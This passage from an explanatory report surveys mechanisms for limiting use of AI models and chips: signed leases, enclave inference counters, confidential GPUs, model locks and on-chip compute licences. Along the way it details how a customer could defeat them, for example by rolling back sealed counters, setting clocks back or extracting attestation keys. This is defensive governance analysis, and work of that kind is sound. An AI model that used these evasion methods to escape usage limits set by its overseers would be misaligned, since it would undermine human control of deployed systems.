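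F5's grace period would give the laboratory more than seven weeks' worth of inferences. The period is far too long for a safety limit, though it may suit a vendor that doesn't want a network fault to shut down a paying customer. F5 applies the same thirty days to a failed verification as to a lost connection. Stopping immediately after an explicit refusal would be stricter, although a user who expected a refusal could block it and still get the full grace period.

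Microsoft's stricter rule can cut off paying customers. *Running LUIS image on Azure container instanse stops after sometime*, a support thread, describes a language container that worked at first and then stopped because it couldn't reach the billing service, even though the user had supplied a valid key. For customers who can't stay connected, Microsoft offers containers that run entirely offline and store their usage records locally. Customers must apply, show that they need to work offline, already have an enterprise agreement or similar, and commit to a plan for a year at a time. Microsoft relies more on vetting these customers and less on frequent contact.

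A safer grace period would extend the time but not the budget. If G is the length of the grace period,

use after the decision ≤ min(B, v × (T + G))

However long the grace period lasted, the laboratory could run no more than the B inferences it had left. An honest laboratory that had already spent its budget would still have to stop.

Failing closed does less damage if users have something else to switch to. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers in safety-critical fields agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and write them into their contracts.

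### Clocks and counters

An expiry date works only if the system has the correct date, because a user who can set the clock back can keep using an expired lease. NVIDIA's licence servers guard against this by refusing a licence if the clocks on the customer's machine and the server differ by more than ten minutes. *NLS client fails to acquire a license with the error* (2026) explains that this also locks out customers whose computers fail to adjust for daylight saving time, which NVIDIA does not consider a bug.

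The issuer can make clock tampering harder by including a timestamp in each lease, so that the system rejects any clock reading earlier than the timestamp in the latest lease. The timestamp still doesn't show how much time has passed since that lease arrived.

A counter works without a clock. If the laboratory stops the clock, the time limit v × T no longer restricts it, but the system still stops after B inferences. If a lease has only a counter, however, the laboratory could save 20,000 inferences and use them a year after the issuer stopped renewing. A lease with both limits is safer, because a laboratory that defeats the clock can still run only B inferences.

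### Renewals that need several signatures

If a single issuer signs all leases, anyone who steals its key can sign unlimited leases, and every user depends on its servers. The system can instead require signatures from at least k of n parties.

If a lease needs signatures from three of five parties, a thief would need three keys to forge one, and two parties could be offline without stopping a renewal. Any three parties could block a renewal by refusing to sign. In general, if a lease needs signatures from k of n parties, any k can grant it and any n − k + 1 can block it.

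Suppose each of five parties is reachable 99% of the time and their outages are independent. A renewal from a single issuer would fail 1% of the time. If all five had to sign, a renewal would fail about 5% of the time. If any three were enough, it would fail about once in 100,000 attempts.

Requiring every signature gives each party a veto, which makes it easy to stop use and hard to resume it. O'Brien and colleagues describe similar arrangements in other industries. Any worker on Toyota's production line can pull a cord to pause production. In a vaccine trial, either the company or an independent safety board can trigger a pause, and during the COVID-19 pandemic AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this process can be cumbersome, and they don't recommend a particular division of authority for AI,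 which is partly a political choice.

### Between full access and shutdown

While an issuer investigates a concern, it can partly renew access by granting a smaller budget, a lower speed or a shorter lease. For instance, it could cut the laboratory's budget from 20,000 inferences a week to 500 a day. Once the old lease had ended, the laboratory could run at most 500 more inferences after any decision to revoke its access.

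The "deployment corrections" described by O'Brien and colleagues include frequency limits, which fall between full access and shutdown. These can cap the number of user prompts, calls the model makes to other software, end users, or applications built on the model. A follow-up paper, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), places all the corrections on a spectrum and notes that developers can combine them.

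These intermediate steps matter because a shutdown may break customers' applications, drive customers away to competitors and, in some industries, endanger lives. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that customers rely on. A temporary cap does less damage, so a company can impose it earlier and on weaker evidence.

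O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance what evidence will trigger a restriction and who can order it. Automatic triggers suit failures that develop too quickly for people to respond, while problems nobody anticipated require human judgement. In one example, a company finds evidence that someone has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to an older model until it fixes the problem.

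Frequency limits would not always be enough. In the case of the destabilised government, the company keeps its restored hourly cap for several months while it identifies those responsible. In another scenario, attackers use a leaked model to break through a different company's safety filters faster than it can repair them. That company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but concludes that the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts, so it shuts down access for everyone.

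Providers already have some ways to limit a customer's access by degrees. According to Ansari, who reviewed provider documents from May 2026, Anthropic can slow, suspend or terminate a customer's access when it finds violations of its usage policy. Google has separate consent and revocation procedures for certain advanced models, including some of the Claude models it hosts. Providers can also change a customer's quota without building anything new.

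These measures work on servers that the provider controls, so the provider can stop a customer without a lease. They offer much less protection if the host is the adversary. Ansari judged none of the 20 mechanisms in the survey adequate against a host with the resources of a state, and only three, including rate limiting, partly effective. Such a host could ignore an order to stop, and a lease would restrain it only if it couldn't alter the system that enforces the lease.

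## Counting inferences inside a sealed model on the user's machine

A customer who holds an ordinary copy of a model can run it as often as the hardware allows. If the program contains a counter, the customer can delete it or load the model's weights into software without one. Some customers can't use a hosted model because the law or their own rules forbid them to send their data elsewhere. The biology laboratory, for example, might hold patients' genomes and so need the model in its own building. The issuer then needs a limit that the laboratory can't remove.

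*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) proposed running the model on the customer's machine inside an enclave, together with a counter that limits its use. Providers at the time typically sold image recognition by the query (Google charged $1.50 per thousand), and an unprotected copy would have allowed customers unlimited free queries.

### Enclaves, sealing and attestation

An enclave is a protected area of a processor and its memory. Other software on the machine, including the operating system, can pass the enclave an input and receive an output, but can't read or alter what is inside. MLCapsule used Intel's version, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which Intel designed to protect secrets even when the machine's owner is hostile.

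An enclave's memory is small and loses its contents when the machine is switched off, so the enclave has to keep its data on the ordinary disk. It protects the data by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key derived from a secret in the processor and the identity of the enclave's code. Only the same code on the same processor can derive the key again.

Attestation lets a remote party check what code an enclave is running. The hardware computes a hash of the code, a short number that changes if any part of the code changes, and signs a report containing it. The remote party checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it expects.

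### How MLCapsule sets up and counts

In MLCapsule's setup phase, the laboratory and the provider would do the following:

1. The laboratory downloads the enclave's code from the provider and reads it to confirm that it sends no data out. It also needs an ordinary program to start the enclave, which it can write itself.
2. The enclave starts and generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, and the processor signs a report that covers the enclave's code and the public key.
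3. The provider checks the report. If the code is right, the provider encrypts the model's weights with the public key and sends them, along with a threshold for the number of queries.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights, seals them and hands the sealed file to the ordinary program, which saves it to disk.

The laboratory can now disconnect from the network. For each query, the ordinary program gives the enclave the input and the sealed file. The enclave compares its counter with the threshold and returns an error if the laboratory has used up its queries. Otherwise it runs the model one layer at a time, returns the result, adds one to the counter and seals the new value.

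Hanzlik and colleagues proved that a customer learns no more about the weights from this arrangement than from querying the same model on a server. The proof assumes that nobody can forge an attestation or break the encryption, and it doesn't cover side channels, such as timing or power use, that can leak a secret. It also doesn't cover the counter, because the adversary in the proof may send any number of queries.

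The enclave processes each input in readable form, so it can check content as well as quantity. Hanzlik and colleagues added a detector for queries designed to uncover details of the model. In a test on images of handwritten digits, it caught all 500 malicious inputs and blocked none of 500 normal ones, adding less than a millisecond per image. They expected stealthier attacks to be much harder to catch. Still, a sealed model could refuse some requests based on their content without anyone outside the laboratory reading them.

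### A signature for each query

The threshold forces the customer to buy queries in fixed blocks. Hanzlik and colleagues describe an alternative in which the provider approves queries one by one. The customer hashes its query and sends the provider only the hash. The provider signs the hash, and the enclave runs the query only if it comes with a matching signature. The hash function must be collision-resistant, which means that nobody can feasibly find two queries with the same hash. Otherwise the customer could run both queries with one signature.

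The provider can't work backwards from a hash to a long and unpredictable query, but a hash doesn't hide a query the provider can guess. Suppose the laboratory's queries differ only in which of roughly 20,000 human genes they name. The provider can hash all 20,000 versions in well under a second and see which one matches. It can also tell when the laboratory repeats a query, because the hash is the same.

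MLCapsule does not include a standard remedy, which is for the laboratory to attach a long random number to the query before hashing it and to give the enclave both the query and the number. The provider would then have to guess the number as well as the query.

| | Local counter | Signed hash | Signed hash with a random number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the provider see the number and timing of queries? | No | Yes | Yes |
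| Can it recognise repeated queries? | No | Yes | No |
| Can it confirm a guess about a query? | No | Yes | No |
| Can the laboratory work offline? | Yes, until the count runs out | Only on queries signed in advance | Only on queries signed in advance |
| When does a refusal take effect? | When the count runs out | At the next unsigned query | At the next unsigned query |

With a local counter, the provider learns about use only when the laboratory asks for more.

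Both methods need changes for language models. MLCapsule's image classifiers always give the same answer for the same picture. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the laboratory could run one signed prompt a thousand times and keep the best reply. The signatures would then limit the number of different prompts but not the number of inferences. The enclave could prevent this by deriving its random choices from the signed hash, so that a repeated prompt produces the same text. It would also have to count tokens, because replies vary widely in length.

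### What the prototype cost, and why it was unsafe

Hanzlik and colleagues measured two image-recognition networks on a desktop computer. VGG-16 took 1,145 milliseconds per image inside the enclave and 736 outside it, a slowdown of 1.55 times. MobileNet took 427 milliseconds inside and 197 outside, a slowdown of 2.16 times. The slowdown varied widely by type of layer. Convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns, typically took about 1.2 times as long inside the enclave, but some fully connected layers took around 25 times as long.

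Memory was a large part of the problem, since an SGX enclave at the time had about 90 megabytes for applications. One large layer took a second until Hanzlik and colleagues changed the software to decrypt its weights in 2-megabyte pieces, which cut the time to about a tenth of a second.

The MLCapsule prototype used SGX because it was simple and widely available, but "MLCapsule" warned that the current generation "should not be used". Other researchers had just published Foreshadow, an attack that extracted SGX's secret keys and compromised the whole system. The attack did not refute the MLCapsule design, which works on any hardware with the same protections. But on 2018 machines, the prototype could not have stopped a determined customer from exceeding a limit.

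### Rollback

A local counter has another weakness, even if no secrets leak from the enclave. Sealing prevents the laboratory from changing the saved counter, but not from replacing the saved file with an older one.

Suppose the laboratory copies the sealed file when the counter is at 0, runs its 20,000 inferences and then puts the old copy back. The enclave decrypts the file and verifies that it is genuine, but nothing in the file shows that a newer one exists, so the enclave allows another 20,000. The laboratory may also be able to start two enclaves from the same file on the same machine and run them at once.

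The counter check at each lease renewal catches only some attempts to reset the count by restoring an old file. At 200 inferences an hour, the laboratory would use up its weekly budget in 100 hours. It could then restore the old file and run another 13,600 inferences in the 68 hours before the lease expired. At renewal it would report a count of 13,600, which is higher than the last reported value and below the limit, so the issuer would see nothing wrong. The expiry date would still cap the week's total at 33,600. If the laboratory could also stop the clock the enclave relies on, neither the count nor the date would limit its use.

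Hanzlik and colleagues acknowledged that SGX was vulnerable to rollback and pointed to two kinds of remedy. One is a hardware counter, a number stored in the machine that can only increase. The enclave increases this number at each inference and writes the new value into the sealed file. When it next opens a file, it compares the file's value with the counter. If an old file contains 0 and the counter is at 20,000, the enclave does not run.

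If the enclave returned the answer before raising the hardware counter, the laboratory could cut the power between the two steps and get an uncounted answer. If the enclave raises the counter first, an honest laboratory loses one inference when the power fails between the steps.

The other remedy is to keep the latest count on other machines. After a restart, the enclave fetches the current value from them and rejects any older file. If several independent parties hold the count, the laboratory would have to corrupt enough of them to pass off an old value as current. This requires a network connection, but not for every inference. The enclave could obtain inferences from the issuer in blocks of 100 and keep the running count only in its protected memory. It would have to obtain a new block after each restart, so restoring an old file would gain nothing, and a crash would waste at most 100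 inferences.

The signed-hash method mostly avoids the problem. The provider keeps the count, so the laboratory has no counter to roll back. If the laboratory restores an old state, it can rerun only queries the provider has already approved.

### Confidential GPUs

SGX enclaves of the MLCapsule era were far too small for a language model. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than 150 times the 90 megabytes of enclave memory that Hanzlik and colleagues had. Large models also usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate chips outside the enclave.

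Newer hardware removes much of this obstacle. Intel and AMD processors can protect an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 GPU has a confidential mode in which it attests to its state and exchanges only encrypted data with the main processor. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these protections slow a model by running versions of Meta's Llama 2 with and without them.

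On an H100, confidential mode reduced tokens generated per second by 4% to 8%, and the loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests at once or longer inputs. On a single Intel processor, the loss was about 5% to 6% with a current SGX enclave and 6% to 11% with a confidential virtual machine. These losses are much smaller than MLCapsule's. Chrapek and colleagues contrast them with homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it and can be up to 10,000 times slower than ordinary computing.

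The low figures apply to models that fit on one chip. When a model was spread over two Intel processors, the performance loss from a confidential virtual machine rose to between 12% and 24%, and SGX's overhead reached 230%. The H100 also handles large models poorly in confidential mode. It does not protect the direct links between GPUs, so secure traffic has to go through the main processor, which adds substantial overhead when a model is too large for a single H100. The H100 also leaves its own memory unencrypted. NVIDIA's next generation, the B100, encrypts both the memory and the links, but no cloud company offered it in confidential mode when Chrapek and colleagues ran their tests, so they could not measure the overhead of the extra protection.

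### Releasing the key only to approved software

With this hardware, a developer can ship an encrypted model to a customer and keep control of the decryption key. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs set out a general design in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), in which a separate key-management service holds the key. The enclave sends this service an attestation report that contains a one-time public key. The service verifies the report, encrypts the decryption key with the one-time key and sends the result to the enclave.

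The parties also have to agree on what the enclave's program does. The customer can't be sure that a program built by the developer doesn't leak prompts, and the developer has the same worry about the model if the customer's side builds the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same published source code and checks that it gets an identical program. With the same check, the developer could confirm that the program includes a counter, and the customer could confirm that the counter reports only the number of inferences.

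For risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved system needs to load the model. They also recommend logging every use of the service to decrypt weights. Such a log shows when someone loaded the model, but not how many inferences followed.

NVIDIA's design for customers' own machines is similar. Its *Required Capabilities* specifies that the key service must release the key only after fresh evidence about the processor, GPU, firmware and software matches an agreed policy. If anything doesn't match, the system must fail closed. It must also log attestations and key releases without recording prompts or replies. The requirements do not include counting inferences.

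A third design, the Weight Custody Manifest, does limit how long permission lasts, but it sets no usage budget. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, released it in September 2026 as an open standard, still in preview. The manifest is a signed file that travels with the model and lists the software versions allowed to run it. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the system running the model must renew its authorisation at a set interval or stop serving and erase the key.

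| Design | What the customer needs before running the model | What limits use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MLCapsule | An attested enclave | A count of queries, or a signature for each query |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic | An attested enclave and a key from the key service | No count; the key service logs each decryption |
| NVIDIA | An attested virtual machine and GPU, and a key from the key service | No count; the system logs each key release |
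| Weight Custody Manifest | An attested system running software on the approved list | A time limit, extended by renewal |

Of the four designs, only MLCapsule limits the number of inferences. The others control which software may run the model and on what hardware.

Adding a budget to the newer designs would require few new components. The developer could approve only serving software that contains a counter and reads its limit from a signed lease. The counter could stay in protected memory, as long as the software never saved the model's key to disk. A restart would then erase both the counter and the key, and the laboratory would have to request the key again from the key service, which could refuse or deduct the unfinished lease from the weekly budget. The service would have to track what it had granted, because if it released the key after every valid attestation, the laboratory would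 get a new budget each time it restarted the machine.

### How far the seal can be trusted

Most of the evidence for the Weight Custody Manifest comes from its maker, OPAQUE, which reports running the key exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, points out that the public demonstration tests much less. It runs as an ordinary program with invented attestation evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 of its checks pass, but they test the protocol's logic and don't check the GPU's cryptographic evidence.

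When Siddique ran the demonstration, the software released the key to an approved version of the serving program but not to a modified one. Siddique adds that approval identifies a program but does not make it safe. If the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the attested copy has it too. A flaw in the counting code would also pass attestation.

A more serious limit is that the laboratory owns the machine. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that its design does not protect against side channels, physical attack or a compromised administrator of the key service. The design assumes that a dishonest operator works through software, but the laboratory has the machine in its own building and can open the case, attach probes to the circuit boards and take as long as it likes.

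A successful attack on the hardware would also be hard to notice. As Pogorelec explains, a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the chip or from someone who has extracted the chip's key. An attacker with that key could imitate an approved enclave in ordinary software, receive the decryption key and unlock the weights. The attacker would then have a complete copy of the model, and the provider could no longer limit its use with a counter or end access by refusing to renew a lease. By contrast, a customer who bypasses the counter on a provider's server gets extra use only until the provider repairs the fault.

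A sealed counter suits a customer who might be tempted to exceed a limit but wouldn't attack the processor in a laboratory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite advice from the research organisation RAND that, for models whose theft would be dangerous, the protected hardware should resist physical attack and the encryption key should never leave it.

### Building authorisation into the model

Some researchers have tried to make the model itself depend on permission, so that a copy would be useless even outside protected hardware. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, define a model that anyone may download but that works properly only with a fresh permission for each input. For an input x, the permission is

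p = σ(h(x), k)

where h(x) is a hash or similar summary of the input, k is the owner's secret key and σ is the procedure that produces the permission. The user sends h(x) to the owner, receives p and gives the model both x and p. Without a valid p, the model returns a poor answer. The owner can count the permissions it issues and refuse the next one, and it learns about as much as the provider does from MLCapsule's signed hashes.

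OML assumes no enclave, so the user can read and change every part of the model. A program that checks a signature and then runs the model would not work, because the user could delete the check. The check has to be built into the model's calculations so that removing it would ruin the model.

Cheng and colleagues prove that such a model can exist if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible for models of that kind. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs that do the same thing. The result is theoretical and doesn't provide a working lock for a large language model. They also prove that perfect security is impossible against a user with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised queries.

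They also show how authorised use can undermine the lock. Under certain assumptions, a user can train a close imitation of the model after collecting N authorised answers, where

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures the complexity of the class of models, ε is the error that the user will tolerate, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the tolerated error quadruples N, the number of answers, so a budget can slow down distillation. However, N answers are enough for an imitation and a clever user may need fewer, so a budget below N does not guarantee that distillation will fail.

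OML 1.0, the version that Cheng and colleagues actually built, is designed to detect unauthorised use rather than prevent it. The model is trained to give distinctive answers to secret questions, called fingerprints. An owner who suspects that someone is running an unauthorised copy can ask these questions, recognise the model from its answers and impose a financial penalty. Cheng and colleagues call this "next-day security". It assumes that the user has something to lose and that the owner can query the copy, so a laboratory that used its copy only in private would be hard to catch.

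AdaLoc, described in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), locks a model by removing a small set of weights that strongly affect its results and using them as the key. On CIFAR-100, a set of pictures in 100 categories, a locked model classified 1.02% of them correctly, about the same as random guessing. With the weights restored, it worked normally. The owner can update the model by changing only these weights, so a customer doesn't have to download the whole model again.

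Wang and colleagues designed AdaLoc for cases where a locked copy of a model leaks. They assume that the thief has limited data to retrain it, and that an enclave or other trusted hardware stores the key and releases it only to authorised users. They exclude attacks on that hardware. AdaLoc can therefore supplement an enclave but can't replace it. It also doesn't count inferences, since one release of the key unlocks the model for all later use. To enforce a budget, the enclave would still have to count inferences and keep the restored weights where the customer could not copy them.

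## Licences that limit how much a chip may compute

A limit can also apply to a chip, whatever model it runs. Under offline licensing, an AI chip works only while it has an unused licence from a regulator, and each licence covers a fixed amount of use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) takes this idea from two earlier research groups and works out the simplest version that a chipmaker could add by updating the chip's firmware, the built-in software it loads when it starts.

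Petrie mainly aimed to support the US export controls on advanced AI chips introduced in October 2022. A stolen or smuggled chip would stop working once its licences ran out. If someone discovered a dangerous capability in a new AI system, regulators could also delay licences more widely.

### One licence, step by step

Each licence is a small signed file that names a chip, carries a licence number and allows a certain number of clock cycles, which are the ticks of the signal that times the chip's work. Petrie's example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

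1. When the chip starts, it checks that the chipmaker signed its firmware.
2. It looks in its memory for a licence that names this chip, has a higher number than any licence it has already used, and allows a reasonable amount of use.
3. It verifies the regulator's signature with a public key stored in the firmware.
4. It permanently records the licence number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it requests one and does no computing until a valid licence arrives.

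Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip is in use, which is a simple basis for regulation. The design only needs to switch a chip on or off, so a finer measure would add little.

The chip loses any unused allowance when the power goes off. Preserving that allowance would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't.

### The security features it needs

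Firmware verification stops the owner from loading altered firmware that ignores licences, but not from loading an older version that the chipmaker signed before licensing existed. Rollback protection blocks older versions by storing a minimum version number that can only rise. After the update that introduces licensing, the chip could send the regulator an attestation that the minimum has risen.

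The chip also needs protected memory that keeps its contents without power, so that it can record which licences it has used. Petrie suggested using spare space in the chip's fuses, which are tiny elements that the chip can change only once. The fuses may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence took up one bit, six-day licences would need more than 300 bits over five years. A chip with 100 spare bits would need licences that last about 18 days to cover the same five years, and longer licences delay the effect of a refusal to renew.

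A chip without suitable memory could instead generate a random number each time it starts and send it for the regulator to sign. The chip would then need a new approval after every restart.

Petrie thought existing chips might support the scheme because NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 describes firmware verification and rollback protection. Rollback protection needs somewhere safe to store the minimum permitted firmware version, so the H100 must have some protected memory, but the brief doesn't specify how much of it is free. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a sturdier version six, but cautioned that the relevant details of chip design aren't public. He expected licensing to be simpler than the restrictions NVIDIA placed on cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards in 2021, since the chip wouldn't have to recognise what kind of work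 it was doing.

### Thousands of checks on one chip

The firmware version has a single licence check, so one successful physical attack on that check could let the chip run without a licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building thousands of separate checks into the circuits of future chips.

Each "security block" generates its own random number, sends it out for approval and verifies the licence that comes back. It keeps its own usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, rises with each valid licence and falls by one with each operation the block authorises. The block also performs a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data across the chip. When its allowance reaches zero, it stops doing that job and the chip produces faulty results. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most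 of the blocks while leaving the ordinary circuits beside them undamaged.

| | Firmware design (2024) | Security blocks (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of licence checks | One | Thousands |
| How the chip rejects a used licence | A permanent record of licence numbers | A new random number for each licence |
| What the meter counts | Clock cycles | Operations that each block authorises |
| Chips it could cover | New chips and some existing ones | Only chips designed with the blocks |

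The blocks hold no secret for an attacker to extract, because checking a signature requires only a public key. Petrie also suggested mixing several kinds of block on one chip, including some that don't use public-key cryptography, so that a flaw in one method wouldn't unlock every block.

The extra circuitry looks small, since Petrie estimated about 40,000 transistors per block, so 10,000 blocks would add 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers 40,000 a tight budget, because experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that protection against side channels and induced faults needs considerable extra space. The blocks also need a way to send out their random numbers, about 10 kilobytes in all. Data centres that keep their machines off every network might worry that other data could leave the same way.

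### A chip's budget and a model's budget

A chip's budget covers everything that runs on the chip, whereas the biology laboratory's 20,000 inferences a week were a budget for one model. If the laboratory owned ten licensed chips, it would have ten budgets and could use them for any models it liked. A counter inside a sealed model limits only that model, so the laboratory could run others on the same machine without limit.

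The regulator has to convert clock cycles into operations and operations into tokens to compare the two kinds of budget. Suppose a chip averages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a plausible rate for a modern AI chip. Five of Petrie's example licences would last it 29 days and cover about 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A chip that spent half its time waiting for data would use up the same licences but perform fewer operations.

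Running a model takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each active parameter and each token. Active parameters are the learned numbers that the model uses for a given token, which in some models are a small fraction of the total. Therefore

tokens ≈ operations / (2 × active parameters)

For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 10<sup>21</sup> operations buy 10<sup>21</sup> / (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) = 5 × 10<sup>9</sup>, or 5 billion tokens.

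Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. The same budget of 10<sup>21</sup> operations would train a model with 1 billion parameters on 10<sup>21</sup> / (6 × 10<sup>9</sup>) tokens, or about 167 billion.

| What the laboratory does with 10<sup>21</sup> operations | Operations per token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
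| Run a model with 100 billion active parameters | 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 5 billion |
| Train that model further | 6 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.7 billion |
| Run a model with 1 billion parameters | 2 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 500 billion |
| Train a new model with 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10<sup>9</sup> | 167 billion |

The figures are approximate. For example, they leave out some computation that grows with the length of the text. But the count is the same in every row, so a regulator who sees only the count can't tell inference from training.

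The regulator also cannot easily choose a chip budget that matches the laboratory's allowance. If each inference uses 2,000 tokens, 20,000 inferences a week on the large model take 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations. A month's budget of 10<sup>21</sup> operations would cover 125 weeks at that rate. If the regulator cut the chip's budget to 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a week, the laboratory could still run 2 million inferences a week on the small model.

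A separate count on each chip also does not limit what many chips can do together. If 10,000 chips each perform 10<sup>21</sup> operations on the same training run, the total is 10<sup>25</sup>, which is the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

Other measurements can help separate training from inference. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signals such as power consumption, network traffic and memory traffic. Researchers haven't systematically tested these classifiers against users who disguise their work, and training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their methods converge.

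### Adding rules about the workload

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let a chip apply rules about what it computes as well as how much. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which each AI chip shares a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, secure processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip pass through the secure processor, which can check, block, encrypt or sign them.

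To limit a training run spread over many chips, each secure processor attaches a "receipt" to the results it passes on, recording how much computation went into them. Suppose one chip sends a result that took 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations and another sends one that took 4 × 10<sup>20</sup>. A third chip combines them with 1 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations of its own, so its receipt shows 8 × 10<sup>20</sup>. If the limit is 10<sup>21</sup>, the secure processors will block any step that would take the total past it. Trusted organisations could obtain licences for a higher limit.

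The same hardware could also require a large model to undergo specified safety tests during training, or encrypt the finished weights so that only approved chips could run them. Those chips might have to apply certain safeguards before they could decrypt the model. One safeguard could be to count the model's inferences, which would let a chip enforce the model's budget.

A regulator wouldn't need to see the whole workload. The secure processor could reduce the full record of a training run to a signed statement that a particular model took fewer than a stated number of operations to train. If the chips enforced the rule themselves, they wouldn't need to report even that. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents with hardware licences, notes that attestation can cover only quantities that hardware measures, such as operations, tokens or running time. It leaves people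 and institutions outside the chip to judge whether anyone was harmed.

Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version of flexHEG would work, but unsure whether it could be secure enough without making chips much slower or more expensive. Companies already sell tamper-responding enclosures for small security processors, but AI chips give off far more heat, which an enclosure would have to let out without leaving an opening for tools. Petrie and colleagues also described an effort to build a demonstration unit from standard parts for less than $5,000, though it was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

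### How mature the mechanisms are

Ansari's taxonomy covers 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari rates them on a four-point scale, and gives some more than one rating because their versions differ.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working prototypes or products exist | Cloud billing records, export controls, physical inspections |
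| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, location checks in software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype exists | On-chip metering, flexHEG, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Training runs that several parties must approve cryptographically |

Ansari rates on-chip metering among the least mature of the mechanisms that an international treaty would need, though in the third category rather than the lowest. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

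Counting operations is the easier part of the problem, since the H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power. NVIDIA built them to help programmers find faults, and they are accessible through firmware and have little protection against a hostile owner. Ansari suggests that adapted counters might suit domestic regulation where providers cooperate, and that enclosed designs such as flexHEG would suit international agreements.

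Petrie's estimate of a year and Ansari's lower rating conflict less than they appear to. Petrie's estimate was for a firmware update that would make cheating expensive but leave chips open to physical attack. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. By then, chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can easily regulate.

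### Objections and the designers' replies

A chip's owner can attack it physically. Petrie conceded in 2024 that the firmware design was vulnerable to such attacks, but expected them to require expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The 2025 design makes each attack even harder. Its main goal is to stop a well-funded private group from unlocking 10,000 chips or more, so a few unlocked chips are acceptable.

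Ansari agrees that even a state couldn't economically modify thousands of chips one at a time, but sees a greater danger in a hidden flaw inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect every chip in a production run. To catch such flaws, Petrie proposes auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips. Ansari thinks it is reasonable to require that tampering cost companies and private groups more than compliance, and that tampering by a state leave evidence inspectors can find.

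Millions of unrestricted chips are already in use. Petrie proposed that governments compel owners to install the new firmware where the law allows it. Elsewhere, owners might have to install it to keep their warranties or their favourable treatment when they apply to buy more chips. These incentives would work on large companies that buy openly, but they offer little to someone who holds smuggled chips. Security blocks can't help with existing chips either. The value of a licence scheme would therefore grow slowly, as new chips replaced old ones.

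Petrie protects against theft of the regulator's signing key mainly by requiring signatures from several independent parties, which a lease can also require. The 2025 paper adds separate keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft would expose only one batch. This matters more for security blocks than for firmware, because the chipmaker builds a security block's public key into the circuit and can't replace it after a theft. The chipmaker's own firmware key needs equal protection, since anyone who held it could sign firmware that bypassed licences.

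Losing a key could be as serious as having it stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would eventually stop working permanently, so Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places. Licences should also last long enough, perhaps days, for owners to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by hand.

An off-switch also gives its controller power over everyone who depends on the chips. Under the flexHEG proposal, the designs would be open to inspection, and chips could not report to anyone without the owner's permission or accept new rules unless a set number of authorised parties had signed them. Owners might also be able to return their chips permanently to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on how many chips can work together. This option would protect owners from increasingly intrusive rules, but it could also let them escape a usage budget introduced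 later. Ansari notes that proposals to share control of an off-switch among countries remain conceptual.

### Deployment and law by December 2026

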